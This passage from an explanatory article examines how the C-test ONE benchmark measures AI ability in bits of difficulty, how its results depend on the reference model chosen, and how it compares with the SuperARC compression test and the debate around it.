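Item response theory could show only that these five items are very hard. C-test ONE places them at 192, 213, 255 and, for two of them, 303 bits, but nobody can check that order until models begin to solve them. Most of the ten items are also arbitrary recipes of this kind, so a system that could work them out might be no better than others at finding a law of nature, where the rule is usually simpler and the data messier.

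Two other tests try to avoid a ceiling by using problems whose best possible answer is unknown. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) asks code-writing models for the shortest program that prints a given sequence, and claims that the benchmark cannot saturate because the length of that program, K, is incomputable. However, each sequence has a shortest program, so scores on a fixed set of sequences have a maximum, even if nobody can prove that a model has reached it. *The Endless Exam* (2026) scores mathematical constructions on a scale with no upper limit, so a model can earn more for beating the best published result. Testers can check answers to either test without knowing the best one, but they cannot tell beforehand how hard a given score will be to reach.

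### What the items are a sample of

Hernández-Orallo intends the method for any broad class of inverse problems, which would include reconstructing rock layers from surface measurements. C-test ONE covers only series of words, numbers and symbols, and its definition does not assign them weights.

The ability score still implies a weighting of difficulty levels. The area under GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted curve is about 160 bits, nearly equal to its ability, so each bit of difficulty counts equally. Hernández-Orallo favoured equal weights in 2014, when he based difficulty on solution length. If the logistic shape is right, having 19 items below 50 bits and only seven between 150 and 190 affects the precision of the ability estimate more than its value.

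Within each level, an item's weight depends on how likely the composer is to propose it and how likely the reference machine is to certify it, so a composer that favoured other items would produce a different test at the same difficulty. The composer's pool contained 350 themes in 61 domains. Cuisine, farming, sport, law and folklore supplied 48 of the 107 valid items, and 63 of the rules involved addition. A model wrote all the descriptions in English, and Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that Western culture dominates.

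The software tries to fill a grid with every combination of up to three retrievals and seven transformations, which should make complicated rules as common as simple ones. The filters undo much of this balance. With Qwen3-14B, 23 of the 32 valid items with at most one transformation were certified, but only two of the 12 with six or more were.

Certification also removes every problem whose rule the reference machine cannot carry out. An example is encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a standard cipher. This rule has a short description, so the item would count as easy under the formula, but the visible terms would look like noise and no examinee could find the rule. Qwen3-14B can't run a cipher unaided, so these items are excluded, but they might pass with a more capable reference machine. Hernández-Orallo is reluctant to delete supposedly easy items just because every model fails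 them, since difficulty would then depend on the test population again.

The test also excludes long calculations that a stronger machine could manage, so it measures how well a model finds rules that are easy to follow once known.

### Changing the reference machine

With the other two reference machines, the months item has a difficulty of 113.5 or 127.7 bits instead of 50.3, because neither could continue the series until it was given the whole rule. The models' abilities change too. These values are the midpoints between the difficulties at which each fitted curve passes through two thirds and one third:

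| Model | Ability with Qwen3-14B | With Qwen3-8B | With Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 239 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 151 | 221 | 153 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 141 | 203 | 152 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 121 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 125 | 98 |

The rankings of all twelve models agree closely across the three machines, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, but models with adjacent ranks can swap places. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 is ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the first machine and behind it with the other two. GPT-5.6 Sol's 239 bits is an extrapolation, since the hardest item that Qwen3-8B certified has a difficulty of 190.

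Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B as the reference machine are about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B. Hernández-Orallo compares this to two temperature scales that both start at absolute zero but have degrees of different sizes. If the comparison holds, it makes sense to say that one model has twice the ability of another, provided both are measured with the same reference machine. The data fit a common zero, but much of the evidence for it comes from two very weak models whose abilities are close to zero on every scale.

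The practical meaning of a bit is less certain. If each extra bit doubles the work, as in Levin's universal search, the 73 bits between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would mean about 10²² times as much search, far too much to describe the actual difference between them. Models don't search blindly, because the visible terms give them clues. Hernández-Orallo leaves a comparison with the computing power used in training and testing to future work.

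A reference machine also fits its own scale better than other models do. Hernández-Orallo gave Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning the 28 items that both had certified. Each machine's successes followed its own difficulty values more closely than the other machine's values, clearly for Qwen3-14B and slightly for Phi-4-reasoning. The two sets of values fit the twelve examinees' results about equally well. A machine's closer fit to its own values is a good reason not to test a model on items it has helped to grade.

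Of the three machines, only Qwen3-14B certified the ten items at the top of the scale, above 190 bits, so the supra-intelligence window depends on a single small model.

### SuperARC's case against human knowledge

Hector Zenil's group at King's College London prefers to remove human knowledge from the test. The university's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) presents SuperARC, which measures how well a system finds short programs that reproduce a sequence and predict how it continues. The group tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and other models. Most answers were programs that just printed the given sequence, and newer versions of a model sometimes did worse than older ones.

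Zenil argues in *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (Nautilus, 2026) that most tests reward machines for behaving like people, who are poor at logic and arithmetic. Science has progressed by compression, for example when astronomers replaced long records of planetary positions with a short model. A test of the ability to compress should not depend on what people happen to know. A system that had discovered new physics but never read a cookbook might fail C-test ONE's item on Michelin stars and the five basic tastes.

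Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences and doesn't require them to be unquestionable, so a reasonable answer may differ from the official one. He also finds the "print" answers, which just list the sequence, unsurprising. In the sequence 0101101110, for example, the runs of ones get longer. Listing the ten digits takes about ten bits, but stating the rule takes more in almost any language, so the shortest program may well be one that prints the sequence. The same answer would be a failure for a long sequence with a simple pattern. C-test ONE avoids the problem because an item is unquestionable only if its rule is clearly shorter than a listing.

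Tests that use binary sequences still depend on the choice of reference machine. C-test ONE makes this choice explicit by naming the model that measures their complexity, but its scale then depends on the model's training data.

SuperARC's results cover models from early 2025. By June 2026 Zenil had told Nautilus that supporters of deep learning were more right than he had first believed. He attributed some recent successes in mathematics to systems that combine language models with symbolic methods, an approach his group had recommended.
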